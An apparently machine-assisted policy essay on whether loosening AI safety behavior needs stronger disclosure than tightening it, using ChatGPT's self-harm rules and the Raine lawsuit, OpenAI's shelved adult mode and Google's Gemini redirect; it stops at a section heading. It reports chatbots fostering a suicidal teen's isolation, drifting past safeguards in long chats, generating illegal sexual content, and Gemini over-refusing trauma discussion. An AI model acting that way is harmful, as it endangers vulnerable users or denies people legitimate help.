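# Should Loosening an AI Model's Safety Behavior Require Stronger Disclosure Than Tightening It?

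## What changes when a model's safety behavior changes

AI companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their language models on their own servers. People use a model through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The company can therefore change the model at any time, and all of the model's downstream users (developers, organizations that deploy it, and the end users of both) then get the changed version.

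Safety behavior is what a deployed AI system refuses, restricts, redirects or warns about. A chatbot may decline to explain how to build a bomb, pass a question about viruses to a weaker model, add a crisis line to an answer about self-harm, or stop to ask before it deletes a file. Companies often loosen or tighten these limits. Whether a company owes people more warning when it loosens a limit than when it tightens one depends on what has changed and on what "more warning" means.

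### The layers of safety behavior

A refusal can come from several parts of an AI system. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes companies make after release into three groups: changes to the model itself, changes to the software around it, and differences between the chatbot and the API. Within those groups, seven layers matter most for safety.

Training changes a model's safety behavior at the deepest level by setting its weights, the numerical values that determine how it responds. A company can train a model further after release and keep the same name. OpenAI did this in October 2025 with GPT-5 Instant, a fast model in ChatGPT, retraining it to recognize signs of emotional distress and point people to crisis resources, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

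Developers around the world have also begun to publish documents on how their models should behave, according to Kembery, Lambert and colleagues' *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026). OpenAI first published its version, the Model Spec, in 2024. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as "our public description of how we want our models to behave." The Model Spec contains hard rules, which no user or developer can override, and a larger set of defaults, which they can. For example, a hard rule prohibits helping a user with a bomb, but a user can override the default against abuse by asking for a mocking "roast."

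OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of the model's present behavior, and acknowledges that training may lag behind it. The Spec also covers only the model, not monitoring, policy enforcement or product features, so a person who reads every revision could still miss a change in what ChatGPT does.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the AI company or a developer places before the user's conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Editing it can change the model's behavior without retraining. In January 2026, OpenAI used a harmless system prompt update to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, reports that an unauthorized edit to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to make frequent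 antisemitic comments in July 2025.

Safety classifiers are separate, smaller models that flag requests or answers in restricted areas. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how they work on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. When the biology classifier flags a request, the system hands it to Opus 5, a model with weaker biology skills. Anthropic calls this handover a fallback. To change what the classifier flags, Anthropic rewrites its list of permitted and restricted content, produces new training examples from that list, and retrains the classifier. Fable 5 itself need not change. A classifier's errors are either false positives (harmless requests it blocks) or false negatives (harmful requests it lets through).

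Default settings apply until a customer changes them. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which sells access to OpenAI's models and turns on a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. A developer who moves an application between the two can therefore see different behavior from the same GPT-5 model.

Access programs make the limits depend on who is asking. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals versions of its Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic also uses signals of how much it trusts an account when refining its safeguards, so two customers may get different treatment for the same request.

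Tool permissions determine what a model may do beyond producing text. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a file system, may need the user's agreement before it spends money or deletes data. If the company removes that requirement, the agent can do these things without asking, even though what it knows and will discuss hasn't changed.

### What can change behind an unchanged name

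Developers select a model by name, but the product behind that name can change. Anthropic's developer documentation says that the weights behind a given model name stay fixed, while the request router (the software that decides where each request goes), the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure for choosing each next piece of text) can all change. Anthropic expects the resulting differences to be minor, but they can be larger, as with the biology update to Fable 5, which was made entirely through the classifier. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) records an earlier case, in which Anthropic redeployed the same model on July 1, 2026 with a new safety filter and the same weights.

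A company can likewise revise its written rules, a chatbot's system prompt, default settings, an access program or tool permissions without renaming anything. The name offers some protection only against changes in training, and only if the developer has chosen a snapshot (a fixed, dated version) over an alias, a name the company can point to a newer version. Even a specific version number may not be enough. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Facchini found that Google disclosed the switch in its changelog, a public list of changes, but not in the model's responses, where a developer's software could have detected it.

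Facchini also tested whether a model's behavior stays the same under a dated name. Facchini asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 how much to invest in a startup, using the same pitch and varying only the founder's name and university, then repeated the test a year later under the same identifier. The extra amount the model suggested for founders from elite universities fell from about €17,000 to about €13,000. The experiment measured bias, not refusals, and Facchini could not establish the cause, but the result is a reason not to treat a dated name as a guarantee of unchanged behavior.

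A silent change is a change to a model's behavior that the company doesn't disclose to the people affected by the time it takes effect. Abraham and Bucknall examined disclosure at nine model providers, using only public documents and ordinary API access. Eight of the nine keep a changelog, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in it. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version of the model the chatbot uses. The changelogs cover new models and prices far better than new behavior in existing models.

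### Loosening and tightening

A loosening is a change after which the system does or permits something it used to refuse, restrict or ask about. Anthropic's biology update of August 7, 2026 is a clear example. Fable 5 had been sending almost all biology questions to a weaker model, including questions about lab results and symptoms. After the update, it did this about 85 percent less often in Anthropic's own testing. It still sent requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

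A tightening is a change that makes the system refuse, restrict or ask about something it used to do freely. In December 2025, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec on users aged 13 to 17. It directs the model to refuse them sexualized or violent immersive roleplay, and to refuse to help them conceal harm. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, so what teenagers experienced may not have changed on the same date as the text.

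Many updates loosen some limits and tighten others. OpenAI's revision of the Model Spec on September 12, 2025 loosened the limits on conversation by replacing outright refusal with "safe completion," in which the model gives whatever part of an answer is safe. Under the same revision, agents should act only within a scope that the user has agreed to and prefer reversible actions, which tightened the limits on tools. A developer of a question-and-answer service and a developer of an automated assistant could have disagreed about whether the update was a loosening or a tightening.

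It can also be hard to tell whether a change to a single rule loosens or tightens safety behavior. In October 2026 OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects, the unintended consequences of an agent's actions, from the top level, which nobody can override, to a level that users can override. Formally, this is a loosening. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regretted the move but reported an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. The revision also added a top-level rule that the model must treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise.

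### What "stronger disclosure" could mean

A company can announce a change to a model's safety behavior months ahead, on the day, or afterwards. The notice periods companies publish today mostly cover the retirement of whole models. Facchini lists six months at OpenAI and at the French company Mistral, 60 days at Anthropic, and no stated minimum for Google's stable models. Facchini could compare the stated period with the notice given in two cases, one at OpenAI and one at Mistral, and both companies gave three months instead of six. Introducing a new system prompt or classifier doesn't retire a model, so a developer cannot count on these notice periods to cover it.

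Who hears about a change depends on how the company announces it. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it would stop writing a blog post for every revision and that readers could follow updates on the Model Spec's own website. Those updates reach people who check the site. An email reaches account holders, and a message inside the chatbot reaches its users, but neither reaches someone who uses a tutoring app built on the model. That person is the app developer's customer, so the developer has to pass the news on.

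Telling a regulator about a change is separate from telling users. A company can give a regulator details it would not want to publish, such as the exact boundary of a classifier, which would help people evade it. But a confidential filing does not help a developer who needs to retest an application, or a parent deciding whether a child should use a chatbot. A public notice may give users all they need but lack the test data a regulator needs to judge whether the change is safe.

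Companies also vary widely in how much detail they give. OpenAI described an August 2024 update to GPT-4o as "Bug fixes and performance improvements." It said it would have liked to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. Anthropic's notice about Fable 5 listed which kinds of question would now get through and which would not, and gave a figure for the overall reduction in fallbacks.

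Readers still have to trust a company's description, however detailed, unless evidence comes with it. Developers usually provide this evidence in a system card, which is published with a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic (2026) also publishes short summaries of its system cards, covering each model's capabilities, safety evaluations and deployment safeguards. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system now running is the one the company tested. After a classifier update, a system card may therefore accurately describe a system that is no longer available.

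Consent and approval go further than ordinary disclosure, which gives customers notice but leaves the decision with the company. Consent would give each customer a say, for instance by keeping the old behavior until the customer opts in to the new one. Approval would require an outside body, such as a regulator, to agree before the change takes effect. The contracts that Facchini examined give customers only the right to leave, without promising them a stable model or notice of changes.

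A company can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. For example, it might announce a change six months ahead but describe it in one vague line, or publish a thorough technical report only on the day the change takes effect and breaks customers' software.

### Three candidate norms

Under the asymmetric norm, loosening a model's safety behavior requires stronger disclosure than tightening it. A company that lets its model answer questions it used to refuse would have to disclose the change earlier, in more detail, with more evidence or to a wider audience than a company that adds a refusal.

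Under the symmetric norm, loosening and tightening a model's safety behavior would require the same disclosure. Abraham and Bucknall propose one such rule, under which a company would have to log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to a system prompt, classifier, routing policy or tool permission, whether it loosened or tightened the limits.

Under the materiality norm, disclosure depends on how much a change matters to the people affected, whether it loosens or tightens the model's safety behavior. Abraham and Bucknall make another, similar proposal that would require a company to evaluate a model again if it starts refusing a fixed set of test requests significantly more or less often. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which behaviors should count.

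## ChatGPT's rules on self-harm, 2022 to 2025

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. In October they amended the suit to allege that OpenAI had twice relaxed ChatGPT's rules on self-harm before Adam's death. Both times, OpenAI had published the new rules in its Model Spec, which few parents or teenagers had reason to read.

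### The family's allegations

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, written for the family, describes three successive sets of rules. From July 2022, the lawyers write, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm, with a line such as "I can't answer that." On May 8, 2024, five days before launching the model GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the first Model Spec. ChatGPT now had to give users who raised mental health problems a space to feel heard, and "should not change or quit the conversation." OpenAI revised the Spec on February 12, 2025, two months before Adam's death. According to the lawyers, the revision moved self-harm from the category of disallowed content to a section that only urged caution.

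The family alleges that OpenAI made both changes to keep people using ChatGPT for longer. They also object that the rules conflicted, since the model had to continue conversations about self-harm without enabling it. "If you give a computer contradictory rules, there are going to be problems," Jay Edelson, one of the lawyers, says in Ostrovsky's *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (2025).

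According to *News Alert* (2025), a press summary of the amended suit, Adam had a few dozen chats a day with ChatGPT in January 2025, and 1.6 percent of them contained self-harm language. By April he had about 300 a day, and 17 percent contained it. The family attributes the rise to the February revision. The timing fits, but the rise could also have come from Adam's worsening state or from OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o in late January and late March.

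### Checking the allegations against the archived rules

The 2022 guideline, which the lawyers reproduce in the complaint, is narrower than their description of it. It covers users who "request certain kinds of inappropriate content," and it defines self-harm content as anything that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm." A request for a story that glorifies suicide clearly fits that definition, but a message from a teenager who feels suicidal is not obviously a request for content. OpenAI may have meant ChatGPT to refuse such messages too, as Edelson PC argues, but the wording does not require it.

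OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) instructs the model not to change or quit the conversation, but also says it "must not encourage or enable self-harm." This ban is one of the Spec's hard rules, while the instruction to stay in the conversation is only a default. *News Alert* therefore reverses their priority when it calls staying engaged the "primary directive" and the ban secondary.

OpenAI illustrated both instructions with sample exchanges. If a user asks for ways to die by suicide, the model should refuse and mention help. If a user admits to suicidal thoughts, the model should respond with sympathy, encourage the person to reach out to someone they trust, and give crisis numbers. In a reply that OpenAI marked as wrong, the model says it feels uncomfortable and proposes another topic. OpenAI therefore seems to have used "change the conversation" to mean changing the subject on someone in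 distress.

The May 2024 document was also a first draft. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form," although parts of the draft drew on documents already used in training. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* describes the Spec as intended guidance for the people who carry out reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. This evidence does not establish the lawyers' claim that the Spec "reprogrammed" ChatGPT. OpenAI may have trained ChatGPT to keep talking before May 2024, under unpublished rules, or only some time afterwards.

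The revision that OpenAI (2025) published in February 2025 added a section called "Do not generate disallowed content," which, as Ostrovsky reported, does not list self-harm. The May 2024 rules had no such section, so OpenAI did not remove self-harm from an existing list. It moved the ban to its own entry, "Do not encourage self-harm," under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations." The ban kept the highest level of authority, and OpenAI added that the model should always advise a user in imminent danger to seek immediate help. *News Alert* describes this as downgrading the ban to an instruction to take care, but the archived text does not support that description.

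Some details of the revision give the family's lawyers a better argument. In May 2024, the ban was part of the section on information hazards. In February 2025, OpenAI classed information hazards as restricted content and ruled out exceptions for informational or historical purposes, but the separate entry on self-harm had no such statement. The guidance on mental health also put more emphasis on continuing to talk. The model "should never change or quit the conversation," and it should help the user feel heard instead of trying to fix the problem.

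That guidance remained a default, and the written rules still ranked the ban above it, so the two instructions conflicted less than Edelson suggests. A trained model might not follow that ranking, though, and OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its production models did "not yet fully reflect the Model Spec."

### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

On August 26, 2025, the day the family first sued, OpenAI published a blog post about its safeguards, *Helping people when they need it most*. The company explained that it trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, which in the United States means the 988 crisis line. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse." OpenAI did not respond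 when Ostrovsky asked in October about the amended complaint.

In the August post, as the family's lawyers quote it, OpenAI also conceded that ChatGPT might first point to a suicide hotline but, after many messages, give an answer that "goes against our safeguards."

The case has since become part of a larger proceeding. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). OpenAI supported coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). On December 1, The San Francisco Focal's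 *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published the same day, describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

Two of the Raines' seven claims accuse OpenAI of failure to warn, which in product liability means not telling users about a product's dangers. The duty to warn differs from a duty to disclose rule changes, because a company could announce every revision and still fail to warn people about a danger that none of the revisions created.

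### Whether the rules became looser

The May 2024 change was a loosening if ChatGPT used to turn away anyone who mentioned suicide and then began to talk with them. If it had only ever refused requests for harmful content, OpenAI may have just written down what the model already did. Finding out which is true would require comparing ChatGPT's answers before and after the change, because the archived rules aren't enough to tell. The February 2025 revision is less clearly a loosening, because OpenAI kept the ban and left it at the top level of authority.

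It is also unclear whether a flat refusal is safer. A refusal withholds dangerous information, but if the model says only "I can't answer that," a suicidal person gets no crisis line and no encouragement to talk to anyone. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI says it worked with mental health experts to teach its model to recognize distress, calm the conversation and guide people toward professional care. A model can refuse a dangerous request and guide the user toward support in the same answer. OpenAI describes training ChatGPT to do both in a later post about warning signs that build up over a conversation.

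Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* reports that more than 170 clinicians contributed guidance to that work and received over 1,800 model responses. In expert evaluations, GPT-5 gave 52 percent fewer undesired responses on suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o. This is evidence that OpenAI improved its supportive approach, by standards it developed with its own advisers. Both models were meant to engage with the user, so the comparison does not test flat refusal.

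The family's lawyers argue that the safest response is sometimes to end the conversation and direct the person to real help, so they don't defend a bare refusal in every case either. The practical disagreement is largely about when ChatGPT should end a conversation and whether it should then hand the person over to someone else.

After the lawsuit, OpenAI kept the supportive approach but added more limits. It retrained GPT-5 Instant in early October 2025. On October 27, it extended the self-harm section of the Model Spec to cover signs of delusions and mania, and told the model not to reinforce ungrounded beliefs. It also added a section called "Respect real-world ties," which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. The Raines had alleged this kind of isolation, quoting messages in which ChatGPT presented itself as understanding Adam better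 than his brother did.

Under the December principles for users aged 13 to 17, ChatGPT should also refuse to take part in self-harm, intervene early when it sees a credible risk, and encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*. These principles tighten the rules for teenagers but don't restore the blanket refusal that the family's lawyers attribute to the 2022 guideline.

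A rule requiring stronger disclosure for loosening than for tightening would have been hard to apply to the February 2025 revision. OpenAI could have pointed to the ban it kept and called the revision a reorganization, while the family's lawyers call it the removal of a safeguard. If the company classifies its own changes, it can determine whether the stronger disclosure duty applies.

A materiality norm avoids that dispute, since a change in how ChatGPT answers suicidal people matters to them in either direction. It would need to be based on severity as well as numbers. Becker's Behavioral Health reports OpenAI's estimate that only 0.07 to 0.15 percent of weekly users have mental health-related conversations. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even the lower figure means well over 100,000 people a week. A rule based only on the share of conversations affected would overlook them.

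### Publishing a change and notifying people of it

OpenAI published the full text of the February 2025 revision on a public website under a dated address and released the source in a repository where anyone with the skill could compare versions line by line. A researcher or lawyer could work out what had changed, as the Raines' lawyers later did.

OpenAI did not notify the people affected by the change in its February 12 announcement, which emphasized customization, transparency and "intellectual freedom" and did not mention self-harm. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it would stop writing a blog post for every update. From then on, a parent who wanted to know about a change would have had to visit the Spec's website, notice a new date and compare two long documents.

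OpenAI's model release notes have no entry for the February revision or for another in April 2025. They first include updates to the Model Spec in September 2025, after the family had sued. The October and December changes on mental health and teenagers each have an entry with a plain summary. OpenAI therefore gave its later tightenings more publicity than the disputed February revision, the reverse of what a norm of stronger disclosure for loosening would require. The difference may reflect a general improvement in OpenAI's disclosure, since the September entry also covers a loosening, the move from outright refusals to "safe completion."

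The public could not rely on the press to report the change. TechYes carried a report that said that under the February Spec the model would not encourage self-harm, and described the handling of controversial topics as a notable shift. The statement about self-harm was accurate, but the report would have given a parent no reason to suspect that anything in that area had changed.

A parent who read the February text could have learned that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to keep talking with a suicidal user, offer sympathy and suggest crisis resources. That might have been reason enough to ask a child about their use of ChatGPT, or to supervise it. A school could have compared those instructions with its own procedures, under which staff may have to bring in a counselor or call a parent. Because the mental health guidance was a default that developers could override, the developer of a tutoring app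 could have instructed the model to stop the lesson and send the student to a named adult.

None of them could have learned from the Spec how ChatGPT behaved. The best evidence came from tests that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025, almost four months after Adam's death. According to Edelson PC, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions when testers sent it a single harmful prompt, but 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns. Adam was exchanging hundreds of messages a day with it, so his parents would have needed the second figure to judge the risk. No summary of the changes to the Model Spec, however prominent, would have included that figure.

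## ChatGPT's adult mode, announced and then shelved

OpenAI publicized a later loosening far more than it had the disputed revision of the self-harm rules. On October 14, 2025, eight months after that revision, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December. OpenAI missed that date and then a second one, and in March 2026 it put the feature on hold indefinitely.

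### From a December launch to an indefinite hold

Altman wrote in the post that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of mental health concerns, and that this made it less enjoyable for users who had no such problems. The company could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases," he wrote, as quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT*. The plan depended on an age gate, a check meant to keep users under 18 away from adult content. It was a change of tone from August, when Altman told a podcast host that OpenAI could be proud of resisting temptations such as a "sex bot avatar," as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) recalled in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*.

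In December, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, delayed the launch for the first time, to the first quarter of 2026, Storyboard18 reported. The stated reason was to improve the company's age prediction software, which estimates whether users are over 18 from how they interact with ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling the software out worldwide in January, and some adults complained that ChatGPT was treating them as teenagers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. This put them under tighter limits, although OpenAI had promised them looser ones.

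OpenAI postponed the feature again in early March, this time without a new date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users right now," according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* quotes the spokesperson as adding that OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time."

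The Financial Times reported on March 26 that OpenAI had paused the feature indefinitely (Sriram, 2026). OpenAI confirmed to the newspaper that it was "on hold" and said it would do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision (Business Today, 2026).

The hold still appears to be in place. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), published in Brazil in September, reports that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica. Meanwhile, on August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17 with stricter limits on explicit sexual content, self-harm and violence, according to Elgan's *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026).

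### What critics said in the open

People began to object within a day. The investor Mark Cuban predicted that parents and schools would lose trust in ChatGPT, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*. Cuban doubted that OpenAI could "age gate successfully enough" and thought the feature might harm young adults too. A member of the California State Assembly focused on emotional attachment, arguing in the press release *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) that the friendly, humanlike personalities Altman had promised in the same post are what make chatbots dangerous for vulnerable young people.

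In a New York Times essay reprinted in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Steven Adler described a case from 2021, when he led product safety at OpenAI. A customer was using OpenAI's technology to run a text-based role-playing game, and the stories often turned into sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abductions. Players started some of these fantasies, and the AI started others. This documented example of the filtering problem was public months before anyone leaked that OpenAI was struggling with it again.

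OpenAI told Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 experience when it could not confidently confirm a user's age, and that adults would have ways to prove their age. Altman wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and that erotica was only one example of giving adults more freedom.

By then the public had heard three of the main concerns about adult mode: attachment, access by minors, and illegal content. Critics could raise these concerns because they knew about the plan, but they had to predict what might go wrong without data on the system OpenAI was building.

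### What came out through leaks

Most of the specific evidence came from people inside or close to the company, who spoke to The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times.

On the same day as Altman's post, OpenAI announced a council of outside experts on mental health and child development. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the council will advise the company, but "we remain responsible for the decisions we make." The public learned of the council's advice on adult mode only through the Journal's reporting in March. When OpenAI briefed the members in January, they unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age gate. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with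 ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach." The company told the council it would go ahead anyway.

The error rate in age prediction also leaked. At one point the software misclassified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Financial Times later put the error rate at more than 10 percent. About 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so if the 12 percent rate held for all of them, the software would treat about 12 million as adults. Not all of them would have looked for erotica, and OpenAI might have required further proof of age. But the promise to default to the under-18 experience in doubtful cases does not protect minors whom the software misclassifies with high confidence.

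OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. The figure mattered to parents even if adult mode never launched, because OpenAI was already using age prediction to decide which users got extra protection from violent and sexual content. A teenager misclassified as an adult could miss that protection.

According to the Financial Times' sources, illegal content was hard to filter because OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material and now had to train them to produce some of it. When engineers used datasets that included sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Journal had separately reported that OpenAI had trouble blocking scenes of child sexual abuse and non-consensual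 acts.

Leaks also revealed that staff and investors objected. The Decoder reports that employees worried about compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme content, and chatbots replacing real relationships. A former senior employee told the Financial Times that the issue was part of why they left. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside."

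In January, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed adult mode. According to TechSpot, the company said it fired Beiermeister for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that the decision was unrelated to any concerns Beiermeister had raised. Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. The public accounts do not settle whether opposition to adult mode played a part.

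The leaks were partly connected to the announcement, which gave journalists a named product and a launch date to ask about. OpenAI had to answer for both. But the announcement alone would not have given the public the error rate or the council's verdict.

### What the notice achieved

The announcement gave people more than five months to object before OpenAI made its decision, and no user was exposed to adult mode during that time. Objections after a change can also succeed. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested, almost 6,000 of them signed a petition, and OpenAI brought the older model back, according to Nolan. But a company can restore a model more easily than it can undo the effects of months of sexual conversations on a 14-year-old, so objections to adult mode were more useful before release.

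Parents who heard about adult mode also had plenty of time before the planned launch to turn on the parental controls that OpenAI had introduced in September 2025, but no evidence has emerged of how many did.

The notice came early and reached a wide audience, but it gave little detail. Altman's post did not set a maximum error rate for the age gate or explain how OpenAI would block illegal content. The public learned only in March, from the Journal, that OpenAI planned to allow explicit text but not explicit images, audio or video. That distinction would have been useful to parents and schools in October.

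The February 2025 Model Spec contained detailed rules that already permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts, as Nolan points out. OpenAI told Nolan that the October plan built on the latest Spec. Yet the large public protest came only after a short post on X. The form of the announcement probably contributed to the protest, but the Raine lawsuit had come between the February Spec and the post, and many people were by then more worried about teenagers using ChatGPT.

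Outsiders also could not test adult mode from an announcement alone. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, could test ChatGPT for Teens because OpenAI had released it. In October 2026 the group reported failures in five areas and called the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Outsiders could have had comparable evidence about adult mode before launch only if OpenAI had given testers early access or published its own results.

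The announcement also caused problems for OpenAI. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Nolan that the company seemed to be telling users who wanted such features that it had heard them. Those users then waited through two missed dates, and the product never came. OpenAI had publicly committed to a deadline without the agreement of the people responsible for meeting it. Futurism, citing the Journal, reported that Altman's promise surprised many staff and executives and that an imminent launch was out of the question.

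OpenAI could have announced, without giving a date, that it planned to allow erotica for adults once the age gate met a stated standard, and that it would publish the test results first. Simo's December statement came closer by making the launch depend on better age prediction, but it still named a quarter. The missed deadlines did little harm to people's safety, because the old restrictions stayed in force while OpenAI worked on the feature.

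### Notice, lawsuits and commercial doubts

Public criticism did not visibly change OpenAI's plan. Altman defended the plan the day after announcing it, and in January the company told its advisers it would proceed despite their objections. The December delay addressed a concern critics had raised about age checks, but Altman had made the launch depend on those checks from the start.

OpenAI would have been under legal pressure even without the announcement. The company already faced the Raine lawsuit when Altman promised erotica, and the case did not stop him. The Next Web reports that by late March OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths and listed them among the top risks to its business in a financial document for investors. A month before the hold, OpenAI acknowledged in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that more lawsuits were coming. The US Federal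 Trade Commission was also investigating how chatbots affect minors, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

Commercial doubts alone may have led OpenAI to shelve adult mode. In the same week, it announced that it was closing Sora, its video generator, as it retreated from what it called "side quests." Sora was already on the market, and its closure suggests that OpenAI was cutting products outside its core business whether or not they involved erotica. The company was also preparing for a possible stock market listing. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* connects investors' concern about adult mode to a recent scandal over xAI's Grok, which had generated fake nude images of real people, including children.

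Accounts of the decision emphasize different causes. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* says that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were reportedly decisive. The Journal's sources, as NDTV summarizes them, attributed the earlier delay to product priorities, internal caution and unsolved technical problems. OpenAI cited the lack of "empirical evidence" on the effects of erotic chats and its focus on core products. None of these accounts identifies the public reaction in October as the main cause.

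The notice may still have had an indirect effect. Altman had not told employees in advance, so many learned of the plan from the post and could start raising concerns then. Months of headlines about erotica may also have increased the reputational risk that worried investors. But staff would have found out about the project anyway when they had to build it, and investors' doubts about its profits did not depend on press coverage. OpenAI might well have dropped an unannounced adult mode for the same reasons, and parents would then probably have heard much less about the age gate's errors.

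## Google's Gemini update of May 2025 and the apps it broke

On May 6, 2025, Google began routing requests for one version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to a newer version. It gave no advance notice, whereas OpenAI gave months of notice for adult mode, which it never released. Developers soon reported that the newer Gemini version refused to discuss sexual violence, which made apps for trauma survivors unusable.

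### A dated name that led to a different model

On April 4, 2025, Google began selling access to gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. "Preview" is Google's label for a model that developers can use before its stable release, and "03-25" refers to March 25, when the first experimental version came out. On May 6, Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 and wrote in its changelog that the March name "will automatically point to the new version of the model." Software that requested the March model could therefore receive answers from the May one.

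The changelog entry mentioned improvements in code and function calling, which lets the model use a developer's own software tools. The launch post, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), disclosed the redirect near the end and told developers that "no action is required to use the improved model." It did not mention refusals. Google released the update a couple of weeks early so that developers could use it before the company's I/O conference. Nothing in the post suggests that a safety problem with the March model required an immediate switch.

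Some developers missed the announcement. In the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one described spending hours looking for a mistake in their own code. A field in the API's responses had shown the May model's name all along, but the developer took it for an error.

Other developers in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* reported that the redirect did not apply on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for enterprise customers, where the March name still worked. They tested the March and May names there, using settings that make a model's answers as repeatable as possible, and compared the text, its length and the probabilities the model had assigned to its words. The results were completely different, so the March name led to different models on two Google services.

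### What stopped working for trauma survivors

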